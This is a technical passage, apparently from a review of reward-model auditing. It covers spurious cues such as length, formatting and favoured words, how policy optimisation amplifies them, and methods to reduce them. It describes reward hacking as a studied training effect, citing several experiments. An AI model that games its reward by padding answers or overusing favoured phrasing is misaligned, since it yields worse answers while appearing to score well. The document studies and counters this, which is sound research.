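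The result also depends on how much weight each prompt gets. In principle, prompts should count more if they are more likely to have produced both completions. An auditor who can run the model that wrote the completions can calculate these probabilities. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the others. (Their formula for this case leaves out Δr₂ in the terms for the other prompts, but the definition and the pseudocode include it.)

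In the example above, increasing the original prompt's weight from 25% to 70% raises the prompt-free gap from 2.19 to 3.40, even though the scores stay the same. At 100%, the whole gap counts as prompt-free. An auditor should therefore report the weights and compare models only on the same prompts with the same weights.

The assumption that a reward is the sum of a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part may also be wrong. Mao and colleagues simulated a reward model that multiplies a prompt-related score by the completion's relative length. Pairs with a shorter chosen completion still mostly had lower estimated prompt-free gaps, so the estimates were useful for ordering pairs even though their values were wrong. The method is not suited to DPO's implicit scores, which can be very unstable when the completion doesn't match the prompt.

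### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues also use the split during training. For each batch, they estimate the prompt-free gaps and train only on pairs whose gap is below a threshold, which they keep updating. They return the other pairs to the dataset to be reconsidered a limited number of times. Gaps can be negative, so the method favours pairs in which the model scores the rejected completion higher when it doesn't see the prompt.

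The first tests of this used two artificial datasets made from SHP and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In one dataset, the chosen completion was longer in 80% of pairs. Ordinary training quickly raised the prompt-free gap for those pairs and lowered it for the others, as expected of a model that learns to reward length. Favouring small prompt-free gaps prevented most of these changes and raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%. Both models still scored only about 30% on the harder chat questions, where guessing would score 50%.

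For the other dataset, they took half of the SHP pairs and added a copy of each with the preference reversed. The copy's prompt also asked for a response "as long as possible" or "as short as possible", whichever made the originally rejected completion the better one.

| Training | Average accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 52.0% |
| With reversed copies, ordinary training | 46.4% |
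| With reversed copies, favouring small prompt-free gaps | 51.6% |

Mao and colleagues attribute the drop to length, which they say is enough to predict the preferences in the reversed copies. But length alone can't predict those preferences, because the longer completion is preferred under one instruction and the shorter one under the other. Mao and colleagues also report that their method prioritized the original pairs, so it may have recovered most of the lost accuracy by training less on the reversed copies, without learning to follow the added instructions.

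Some of the larger experiments used 300,000 pairs from RLHFlow, and others used SHP. The comparison includes RRM, an earlier method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data.

| Base model | Training data | Ordinary training | RRM | Favouring small prompt-free gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | RLHFlow | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | RLHFlow | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | SHP | 63% | 67% | 72% |
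| Mistral 7B | SHP | 55% | 58% | 64% |

These RewardBench accuracies are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations between 1 and 4 points. Mao and colleagues report the best of several settings, but this probably makes little difference, because the four settings they compared for Llama on SHP all scored between 70% and 72%.

The new method also made SHP-trained reward models better at selecting responses. When each model picked the best of 32 responses from the same language model, the length-adjusted win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8% with ordinary training, 41.1% with RRM and 44.7% with the new method. When the reward models labelled pairs for DPO training, the new method led RRM by only 1.1 points (40.6% against 39.5%), which is within the variation between runs.

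These results are good evidence that the training method helps, at least on these datasets. They are less direct evidence that the models use the prompt more, because RewardBench measures accuracy with the original prompts. Repeating the swap test on the trained models would check this more directly.

### Removing the question from a mathematics problem

Another version of the test deletes the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried this on four reward models for mathematical reasoning. These models estimate whether a solution is correct, and developers train them on solutions labelled right or wrong rather than on preference pairs.

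For one of the models, the study plots how much each solution's score changed. Removing the question changed the scores least, attaching another problem's question changed them moderately, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The paper gives no single value for the effect of replacing the numbers.

It does give figures for how well the reward models select solutions after the question has been removed or swapped. A language model writes several solutions to each problem (16 for the Skywork reward models, 8 for the Llama ones), and the reward model picks one. The table shows how often the picked solution was correct, averaged over four mathematics tests.

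| Reward model | No selection | Original question | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 8B, judges the outcome | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, judges each step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Removing the question lowers the Skywork models' results by less than half a point, but even with the question, selecting with these models is only two or three points better than no selection. Selecting with the Llama models gives a larger gain, and removing the question eliminates about a quarter of it. For the Llama model that judges the outcome, removing the question lowered the result as much as removing the first half of each solution (32.2% in both cases). The paper's description, "minimal impact", therefore fits the Skywork results better than the Llama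 ones.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. But when the Llama reward models are given the wrong question, the solutions they select are no better than those the language model produces without them. This suggests that they do use the question, because the wrong question would not affect their selections if they ignored it.

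A solution usually repeats enough of the problem that the model can score it without the prompt. If it says "Anna had 12 apples and gave away 5", the question is easy to guess. Removing the prompt therefore tests only whether the model needs it. Changing the prompt to give Anna 15 apples tests whether the model uses the prompt when it is there, because the solution is now wrong and its score should fall.

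### Editing one surface feature

Swapping prompts can show that a preference doesn't depend on the prompt, but it doesn't show what causes the preference. To test whether a feature is the cause, the auditor can edit only that feature in many completions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, and measure how the score changes. The words that contribute most to the word-count classifier's predictions are natural candidates for this test.

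Suppose adding "Certainly!" to the start of a reply raises its reward score by 0.8 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model then predicts that people will choose the edited reply over the original with a probability of σ(0.8), or 69%. If people choose it only half the time, the model scores the word too highly.

The auditor should also make some neutral edits, such as replacing one ordinary opening with another. If these change the score almost as much as adding the feature does, the model may be reacting to any change in the text. Another useful test is to add the feature only to rejected completions and count how often this reverses a correct ranking. A bonus of 0.8 points will reverse few correct rankings if the chosen completion usually leads by five points, but many if it usually leads by half a point.

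Combining the edit with different prompts tests whether the preference depends on the request. Take invented results for turning prose into a list:

| Prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Doesn't mention format | +1.2 |
| Asks for a list | +1.5 |
| Asks for prose | +0.9 |

This model responds to the instruction, since the bonus for a list is larger when the user asks for one. But it still rewards lists when the user has asked for prose, so its general bias toward lists outweighs the instruction.

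An edit meant to change one feature of a reply rarely changes only that feature. Shortening a reply may remove a useful detail, and turning it into a list may make the order of the steps clearer. Each edit also tests only the feature the auditor thought of, and only in the kinds of text the auditor edited.

### Scoring every token as an answer

Scoring every token as a one-word answer to a prompt can reveal word preferences that nobody thought to look for. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten openly available reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for the Llama 3 models and 256,000 for the Gemma models.

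The models differed considerably, even when the same developer had trained them. One developer's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave its highest score, 4.6, to "LOVE" and its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The same developer's 3-billion-parameter Llama model ranked "freedom" first. Its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments of program code, but they also included "Homosexuals", at −11.3.

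Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups score low because they appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected examples of the training data. That would be a word-level shortcut, but they had no detailed records of the training data to confirm this explanation. They also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where visitors vote on which of two things they rank higher. Out of more than 7,000 entries, "Black people" ranked about 203rd with the visitors and around 6,591st with the models. The visitors aren't a representative sample, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss.

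The reward models did use the prompt. When Christian and colleagues replaced "greatest" with "worst" in it, negative words scored higher. But some penalties persisted. In a search for the lowest-scoring short token sequences with the Gemma model, "Jews" appeared in the results for both prompts.

The same search also found high-scoring sequences, such as `**LIFE.`, which scored 9.4 as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. No single token scored above 4.6, so the asterisks and full stop must have added at least 4.8 points.

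More common words also tended to score higher. The next table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant association between word frequency and score, before and after controlling for how positive or negative each word is.

| Prompt | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| "Best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "Greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "Worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

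Christian and colleagues interpret this as a preference for familiar words that may come from the base models. The evidence is mixed, because the association mostly disappears for "best" once positive words are taken into account. Their comparison of full token rankings gives some further support for inherited preferences, since reward models built on the same base model had slightly more similar rankings than their benchmark positions alone would predict.

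The main limitation of scoring words on their own is that reward models almost never have to score one-word answers. A word's score doesn't show how much it affects the score of a longer text, where the surrounding words change what it means. A low score is best treated as a reason to test the word in ordinary sentences. An auditor could also compare the token scores with the word-count classifier's weights. Words on which the two disagree are good places to look for preferences that don't come from the dataset.

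### Inspecting internal features

An auditor with access to a reward model's hidden states can look for recurring features and remove them one at a time to see how the score changes. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* does this with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. The project trained sparse autoencoders at six layers and found 32,000 features in each layer. It used an approximation that takes little compute to select the 300 features that seemed to affect the score most, then removed each one to measure its actual effect.

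One feature responded to "I don't know". In one pair, removing this feature raised the chosen completion's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score of completions containing a web address, or raised the score of those containing "Thank you. No problem!". Adding that phrase to a correct answer about the capital of France did raise its score.

A reader of the post then counted the strings in the HH-RLHF training data. When only one response in a pair contained the opening characters of a web address, that response was rejected in 940 pairs and chosen in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 rejected and 165 chosen. The model's penalty for web addresses therefore matches a strong word cue in the data, while the cue for "I don't know" is much weaker.

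Removing the features usually explained only part of the score difference. The project found these features using the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, so it probably missed features that matter in closer comparisons. The model was also old and not very accurate. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to newer models, including two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

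The same reader pointed out that a model might penalise web addresses in short invented examples but score them more accurately in replies like those it was trained on. The 199 pairs in which only the chosen reply had a web address would be a good test of this. If the model ranks most of them correctly, other features must be outweighing the penalty.

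## What happens when a language model is optimised against a shortcut

Training a policy on a reward model's scores can turn a slight preference for a word into heavy use of it. The amount of use depends on the word's weight and on how strongly the training penalises changes to the policy. If the reward is based only on word counts, a short formula gives this amount.

### From a token's weight to its frequency

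Developers usually train the policy q to maximise

E_q[r(x, y)] − β KL(q ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q ‖ π₀) is the average of log [q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over completions that the policy writes. It is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define

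q*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β KL(q ‖ q*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the optimum. Dymetman (2026) proves this in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* and notes that researchers in several fields found the same formula independently.

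With a word-count reward, r = w · n(y), each occurrence of token j contributes a factor of exp(wⱼ/β) to exp(r/β). If a token has a weight of 0.05 and β is 0.1, each occurrence multiplies the completion's original probability by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, and four occurrences multiply it by about 7.4. Dividing by Z(x) then rescales all completions to the same prompt equally, so a completion becomes more probable only if its exp(r/β) is above the average for that prompt.

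The effect grows very quickly with the weight. The next table assumes an artificial language model that picks each word independently and always writes the same number of words. Only one word has a nonzero weight, and its initial probability is 1 in 1,000.

| Weight | Factor per occurrence (β = 0.1) | New frequency per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| 0.4 | 55 | 52 |
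| 0.8 | 2,981 | 749 |

The last weight is the one "steps" had in the earlier example of a fitted classifier. If that classifier were used directly as the reward, "steps" would make up three quarters of the text. A real language model gives such text an extremely low probability, which limits the repetition. Training also usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the policy's change than to its size.

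### Length

A reward for length gives every token the same small weight c, so each extra token multiplies a completion's probability by exp(c/β). Suppose the starting model has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, which gives an average length of 100 tokens. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy's average length is 198 tokens when c = 0.0005 and about 20,000 when c = 0.001.

At a slightly higher weight, 0.00101, no optimum exists. Each extra token then raises the factor exp(r/β) by a larger proportion than the starting model's 1% chance of stopping lowers the probability, so the sum Z(x) is infinite. Dymetman rules this case out by requiring Z(x) to be finite, which it always is if completions have a maximum length. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, a weight of 0.00101 would spread lengths almost evenly up to the cap, while a weight of 0.002 would make about half of all completions reach it.

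Real models tend to stop when the answer is finished rather than at random, so their lengths are less sensitive than this. Still, length needs far less weight than a single word, because it applies to every token.

### Selecting the best of n samples

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy, by sampling n completions and keeping the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n selection. If F(r) is the share of the starting model's completions that score at most r, and ties are negligible, selection multiplies a completion's probability by

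n F(r)ⁿ⁻¹,

as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) sets out. With n = 8, the factor is close to 8 for the highest-scoring completions, 3.8 at the 90th percentile and 0.06 at the median. Higher scores always get larger factors, so selection pushes the policy in the same direction as training does. For example, if 10% of completions contain a favoured word and the reward depends only on that word, the best of eight contains it 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸).

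The factor can't exceed n, so best-of-n can't produce the runaway length described above. Within that limit, the two methods can behave alike. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applied both to pools of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, using imperfect reward models. As those models were trained on more preference comparisons, the gain in the study's reference measure of quality followed the same curve under both methods.

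KL divergence is a poor way to detect overuse of a single word, because a policy can pick up a noticeable verbal habit while the divergence stays small. In the artificial model above, using the word 65% more often produces a KL divergence of only about 0.09 over 500 words. Best-of-2 selection produces about twice that, log 2 − ½ or about 0.19.

### How much of the reward gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much response length explained the gains from reinforcement learning. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, using three datasets. WebGPT has human preferences between long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by votes, and RLCD has synthetic conversations in which a language model was prompted to write the worse reply.

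"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" groups completions by length in 20-token ranges and compares rewards before and after training within each group. It counts gains within a group as the non-length part of the improvement, because they can't come from completions shifting into longer groups.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that used only length, giving the highest reward to answers of a target length and less to shorter or longer ones. To compare the resulting policies, they had 12 simulated raters, built on OpenAI models, choose between each policy's answer and the starting model's.

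| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

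The length formula did about as well as a trained reward model in all three settings.

The 2.0% for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because few completions from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the non-length share of the gain was 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. Length still accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain by writing more.

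Length alone doesn't explain the win rates either. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. The simulated raters may also have had a length bias.

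The reward models exaggerated a weak link between length and human preference. Always picking the longer answer matches only 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, but the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 among completions to the same prompt.

### Length in later work

Evaluators responded by adjusting for length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

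*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B against a reward model still doubled its average answer length on the chat test Arena-Hard-Auto, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The model was trained with GRPO, which compares each completion's reward with the average for other completions to the same prompt. With a modified reward, the average length hardly changed (1,178 tokens) and the test score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the model could improve substantially without most of the extra text.

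Longer answers can also be better. In *GIFT* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a new method produced answers averaging 4,291 tokens, compared with 2,203 when trained with GRPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was higher too, at 48.8% compared with 35.3%. Length control is a statistical adjustment and may not remove every advantage of a long answer, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to length alone.

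A length preference can return even after developers have trained it out of the reward model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) used a reward model designed to resist length bias. Policies trained directly on its scores showed much less length bias than policies trained with DPO on chosen and rejected labels derived from those scores. The paper conjectures that reducing the scores to binary labels loses the correction for length.

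### Words that became more frequent after training

Huang and Goyal checked whether a policy learns the tokens that distinguish chosen from rejected responses. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat with DPO on those of their pairs in which a stronger model had written every chosen response. They calculated each token's average share of the model's AlpacaEval answers before and after training, and compared the largest increases with the largest differences in the training pairs.

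The asterisks and the supposed emoji token mentioned earlier were prominent in both lists. That token's code is actually the code for a line break. Of the ten tokens that increased most, the paper classes five as emoji tokens and most of the others as stylistic.

The effect on quality is less clear than the effect on style:

| | Before training | Stronger model always chosen | Reward model picks the chosen response |
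|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 10.4% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 12.6% | 13.3% | 14.1% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 8.9% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 5.41 | 5.24 | 5.52 |

The last two columns use the same responses with different labels. When the stronger model's response was always labelled as chosen, AlpacaEval answers became 22% shorter, which may explain why the raw win rate fell while the length-controlled one rose. The lower Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores suggest some real harm, but Huang and Goyal didn't test whether the formatting caused it.

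Their mathematics experiment is more worrying. People wrote the chosen solutions and the model wrote the rejected ones. Digits were more common in the chosen solutions, and after training the model wrote more digits, often in repetitive and meaningless calculations. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in a released model. They had the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" occurred 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the instruction-trained model's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

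To test whether raters might have caused such increases, researchers showed people 30 pairs of abstracts matched for length, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. In 4,039 ratings, people preferred the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

Even a preference this small can have a visible effect. The odds of preferring the wordier abstract are 0.524/0.476, or 1.10, so a reward model that learned exactly this preference would, at β = 0.1, multiply that abstract's relative probability by 1.10¹⁰, or about 2.6. This is far less than the increase for "nuanced", and when the wordier version contained "nuanced", it was preferred only 46.6% of the time. Preference training may well contribute to word overuse, but this experiment doesn't explain "nuanced", the most extreme case. The two Llama versions also differ in other training besides preference training.

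### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clearer link between a reward and a word. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors.

The investigation led to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. During training, a separate reward encouraged the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward favoured the outputs containing either word.

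The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. The optimal policy in the formula treats each prompt separately, so it would have used the words more often only with that prompt. In practice, one network answers all prompts, and training it on some changes how it answers others.

Training on the model's own outputs probably made the habit harder to remove. OpenAI describes a loop in which outputs containing the words become training examples for the next round. It found many such examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with unusual numbers of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

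The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the company also gave its coding tool, Codex, an instruction. Willison (2026) quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant to the request.

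This was a reward for one style, not a general reward model trained on human preferences. OpenAI also doesn't report how much higher the creature outputs scored, or the result of repeating the training without the reward. But there is a good case for OpenAI's explanation, because the creature outputs were concentrated in one personality, the reward scored them higher, and they spread during training.

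### When a shortcut does little harm

The same mathematics gives the cost of optimising the wrong reward. Suppose q_true is the best policy under the true reward and q_used is the best policy under the reward model, with the same β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that using the wrong one lowers the true objective (true reward minus the KL penalty) by

β KL(q_used ‖ q_true).

If the reward model's score is the true reward plus an error s, this loss is approximately

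Var(s) / (2β),

where the variance is over completions that q_true would write to one prompt. The approximation holds for small errors, and it is exact if s has a normal distribution. An error that adds the same amount to every completion does no harm. A larger β reduces the loss from a given error, because the policy stays closer to the starting model.

Suppose a reward model wrongly adds 0.01 points per token, and β = 0.1. If the lengths of the best policy's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the error makes the average answer 250 tokens longer and the policy loses 1.25 points. With a standard deviation of 5 tokens, the average answer grows by 2.5 tokens and the loss is about 0.01 points.

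Using one rare word 65% more often over 500 words, as in the artificial model above, lowers the score by about 0.009 points. That fits OpenAI's remark that a single goblin could be harmless or even charming. But the calculation scores each answer separately, and a person who reads many answers also notices the repetition.

Strengthening the KL penalty does not reliably control a particular shortcut. When Singhal and colleagues tripled it, average length after PPO fell from 230 to 120 tokens on WebGPT, but only from 257 to 250 on Stack, and rose from 94 to 97 on RLCD. In all three settings, the simulated raters preferred the ordinary PPO policy to the one with the stronger penalty.

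A shortcut also does little harm if it tracks quality. *Cliff* (2026) analyses GRPO with a reward for correct answers and shows that training pushes towards longer answers only when the correct answers in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. Length is then a by-product of correctness, and padding a wrong answer does not raise its reward.

The cue has to keep tracking quality over the whole range that the policy reaches. Suppose answers to a type of question improve up to 300 tokens and get worse after that, and the preference data contains only answers of 100 to 250 tokens. A reward for length would be right about almost every pair in the data and would still be useful for a policy that writes 280 tokens, but it would favour the worse answer for a policy that writes 600. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found a similar turning point for reward models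 in general, with true reward declining once the KL divergence passed a certain level.

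## Reducing a reward model's reliance on surface words

An auditor who has found a shortcut can change the preference pairs, the training loss or the finished reward model. Changing the pairs or the loss means training the model again. Editing the finished model takes much less compute, but it works only for preferences that the model represents in a simple form. Any of these repairs can overcorrect, so that the model rewards the opposite of what it rewarded before.

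### Rebalancing the preference pairs

The simplest fix is to weight the training pairs so that the surface feature no longer predicts the label. Suppose the longer completion won in 70 of 100 pairs. Weighting each of those 70 by 3/7 and each of the other 30 by 1 gives both sides a total weight of 30, so a bonus for length no longer lowers the loss. Discarding 40 of the 70 would also balance the data, but it would leave only 60 pairs, while the weighted data is equivalent to about 84 equally weighted pairs.

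Balancing the data reduces its effective sample size more when the cue is stronger. If the longer completion won in 90 of the 100 pairs, the effective sample size would be only 36.

The word-count classifier from the audit can extend this to many words at once. If it gives a pair's actual label a probability of p, the pair gets a weight of 1 − p. A classifier that used only length would give the 70 pairs a weight of 0.3 and the other 30 a weight of 0.7, which again balances them (21 on each side). The probabilities should come from a classifier fitted to other pairs, because it will be overconfident about the pairs it was fitted to. Mislabelled pairs are a problem because the classifier often gives their labels a low probability, so they get large weights.

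Like matching in the audit, balancing can remove useful signal. If longer answers often win because they cover more, a model trained on data balanced for length also learns less about coverage.

### Surface edits as probes

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, choose the weights by testing the reward model as it trains. Before training, they use rules to make edited versions of each chosen response. The edits keep the content but neutralise formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases. During training, the current model scores these versions against the unchanged rejected response. A pair's sensitivity is

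s = (average change in the chosen response's lead) + μ × (share of edits that reverse the ranking),

where changes count as positive in either direction and μ sets the penalty for a reversal. The pair's weight in the Bradley–Terry loss is 1 − s, or 0.1 if that is larger.

For example, if the chosen response leads by 1.2 points and its two edited versions lead by 0.9 and 0.7, the changes are 0.3 and 0.5. The sensitivity is 0.4 and the weight is 0.6. The edited responses serve only to measure the model's sensitivity and are never used as training pairs, unlike those in the counterfactual training of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

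Liu and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, which separates style from correctness. Each prompt has a better and a worse response, both written in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, *Patterning in Practice*, 2026). The better response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, and the worse response does in Hard pairs. In Normal pairs, the styles match. A scorer that rewarded only elaborate style would get 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal (all ties) and 0% on Hard. A scorer unaffected by style should do about equally well on all three.

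| Reward model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

Accuracy rose on Hard and Normal without falling on Easy, so the models seem to have become better at judging content. But they still rely heavily on style. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy narrowed only from 50 to 41 points for the smaller model and from 41 to 36 for the larger one.

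The weights need to be recalculated as the model trains. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy was 66.4%, below the 69.0% from ordinary training. Recalculating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%. An untrained reward model hasn't yet learned the shortcut, so the changes in its scores when responses are edited reveal little about which pairs will cause problems. Recalculating requires an extra pass through the model for every edited response at every update.

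Liu and colleagues edit only the chosen responses, which they list as a limitation, but this may also help. When a cue occurs only in the rejected response, the pair keeps most of its weight, and such pairs teach the model not to rely on the cue. A clearer weakness is that a pair loses weight whether the edit raises or lowers the score. If a model wrongly penalizes lists, a pair whose chosen response has a list could correct this, but the pair loses weight because removing the list changes the score.

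### Completions borrowed from other prompts

Reweighting can't teach a reward model to use the prompt if none of the pairs require it. Developers can add pairs that do by taking a prompt, labeling one of its own completions as chosen, and labeling a completion written for a different prompt as rejected. If the prompt asks about soup, even a mediocre answer is usually better than an excellent answer about tax. *RRM: Robust Reward Model Training* (2024) is an early example of this method.

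The same idea works on ordinary web text, without any preference labels. A developer cuts each document into an opening, which serves as the prompt, and a continuation. In a batch of B documents, each continuation is right for its own opening and wrong for the other B − 1. These wrong matches are called in-batch negatives. For opening i, the model gives continuation j the probability

exp(r(xᵢ, yⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(r(xᵢ, yₖ)),

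and the loss is the average of −log of the probability it gives to each true continuation.

A score that ignores the opening gives the continuations the same probabilities p₁, …, p_B every time. Each continuation is the right answer exactly once, so the average loss is

−(1/B) Σⱼ log pⱼ.

Because the probabilities sum to one, this average is smallest when they are all equal, so it is never below log B, the loss from guessing. With eight documents, log B is 2.08. If the model gives a well-written continuation a probability of 0.65 and the other seven 0.05 each, it is right about one opening, but its average loss rises to 2.68. However good the text is, a prompt-free preference for it raises the total loss on the other openings by more than it lowers the loss on its own. With two documents, the bound is the log 2 derived earlier for mirrored pairs.

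However, as in the swap test with random prompts, the model can pass by matching the topic, without using an instruction such as the one about the letter g. Negatives from similar prompts are harder, but some will be mislabeled because they are also acceptable answers to the prompt.

Adding borrowed completions also leaves the original pairs in the training data, so the model can still learn the shortcut from them. For the 100 pairs in which the longer completion won 70 times, the best weight on "longer" is log(70/30), or 0.85, if length is the model's only feature. Adding 100 borrowed comparisons in which the longer completion is right half the time makes it right in 120 of 200, which lowers the best weight to log(120/80), or 0.41.

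That calculation assumes that the model can't tell the borrowed completions apart by topic. If topic alone already puts the right completion four points ahead, training on the borrowed comparisons pushes a length weight of 0.85 down only about a twelfth as hard. The model may learn to use topic and keep most of its preference for length. RRM still beat ordinary training in the experiments by Mao and colleagues, so the added pairs can help even when they don't remove a particular shortcut.

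### Penalties in the loss

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, keep the pairs as they are and change the loss. Their method is called PRISM, but it has no connection with the PRISM dataset of user ratings. The developer supplies measurements Φ of each suspected shortcut, such as length or a language model's rating of how flattering a response is. The loss for a pair becomes

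−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − λ₁K),

K = Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−‖Φⱼ(y⁺) − Φⱼ(y⁻)‖² / ωⱼ²).

The weights αⱼ sum to one, and ωⱼ sets how large a difference in feature j must be to count. K is close to 1 when the two completions are alike in all the measured features and close to 0 when they are very different.

Subtracting λ₁K means the model needs a larger lead on closely matched pairs to reach the same loss. With λ₁ = 1 and a lead of two points, the gradient factor is σ(−1), or 0.27, for a perfectly matched pair and σ(−2), or 0.12, for a very different pair, so the matched pair has more than twice the influence. Giving matched pairs more influence resembles the matching used in the audit.

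PRISM also adds a penalty for each feature, equal to the squared correlation between scores and that feature across a batch. A batch mixes different prompts, so this correlation can be zero even when the model scores longer answers higher on every prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 2 and 3, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 1.5 and 2.5. The correlation over all four answers is zero, but the longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts. Comparing score gaps with length gaps within each prompt would avoid this problem.

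Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy on preference data that differs from the training data, and policies that rely less on the shortcuts. Their theory treats surface changes as a mathematical group, so every change must be exactly reversible. Rewriting text probably doesn't meet that condition, but the loss above requires only the measurements.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same difference between pooled and within-prompt results when they tested an existing length correction, which adjusts a finished model's scores. They used five reward models to score 64 candidate answers to each of 512 prompts. The correction lowered the average size of the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation, the only one that matters for choosing the best answer to a prompt, rose from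 0.10 to 0.116.

Correlation also misses curved relationships. If a model gives 1 point to answers of 200 tokens and 0 to those of 100 or 300, and the three lengths are equally common, the correlation is zero even though length determines the score. Mutual information, which measures any kind of dependence, is 0.92 bits here. Information-theoretic debiasing therefore penalises the mutual information between the score and the unwanted feature, while training the score to stay informative about the preference label.

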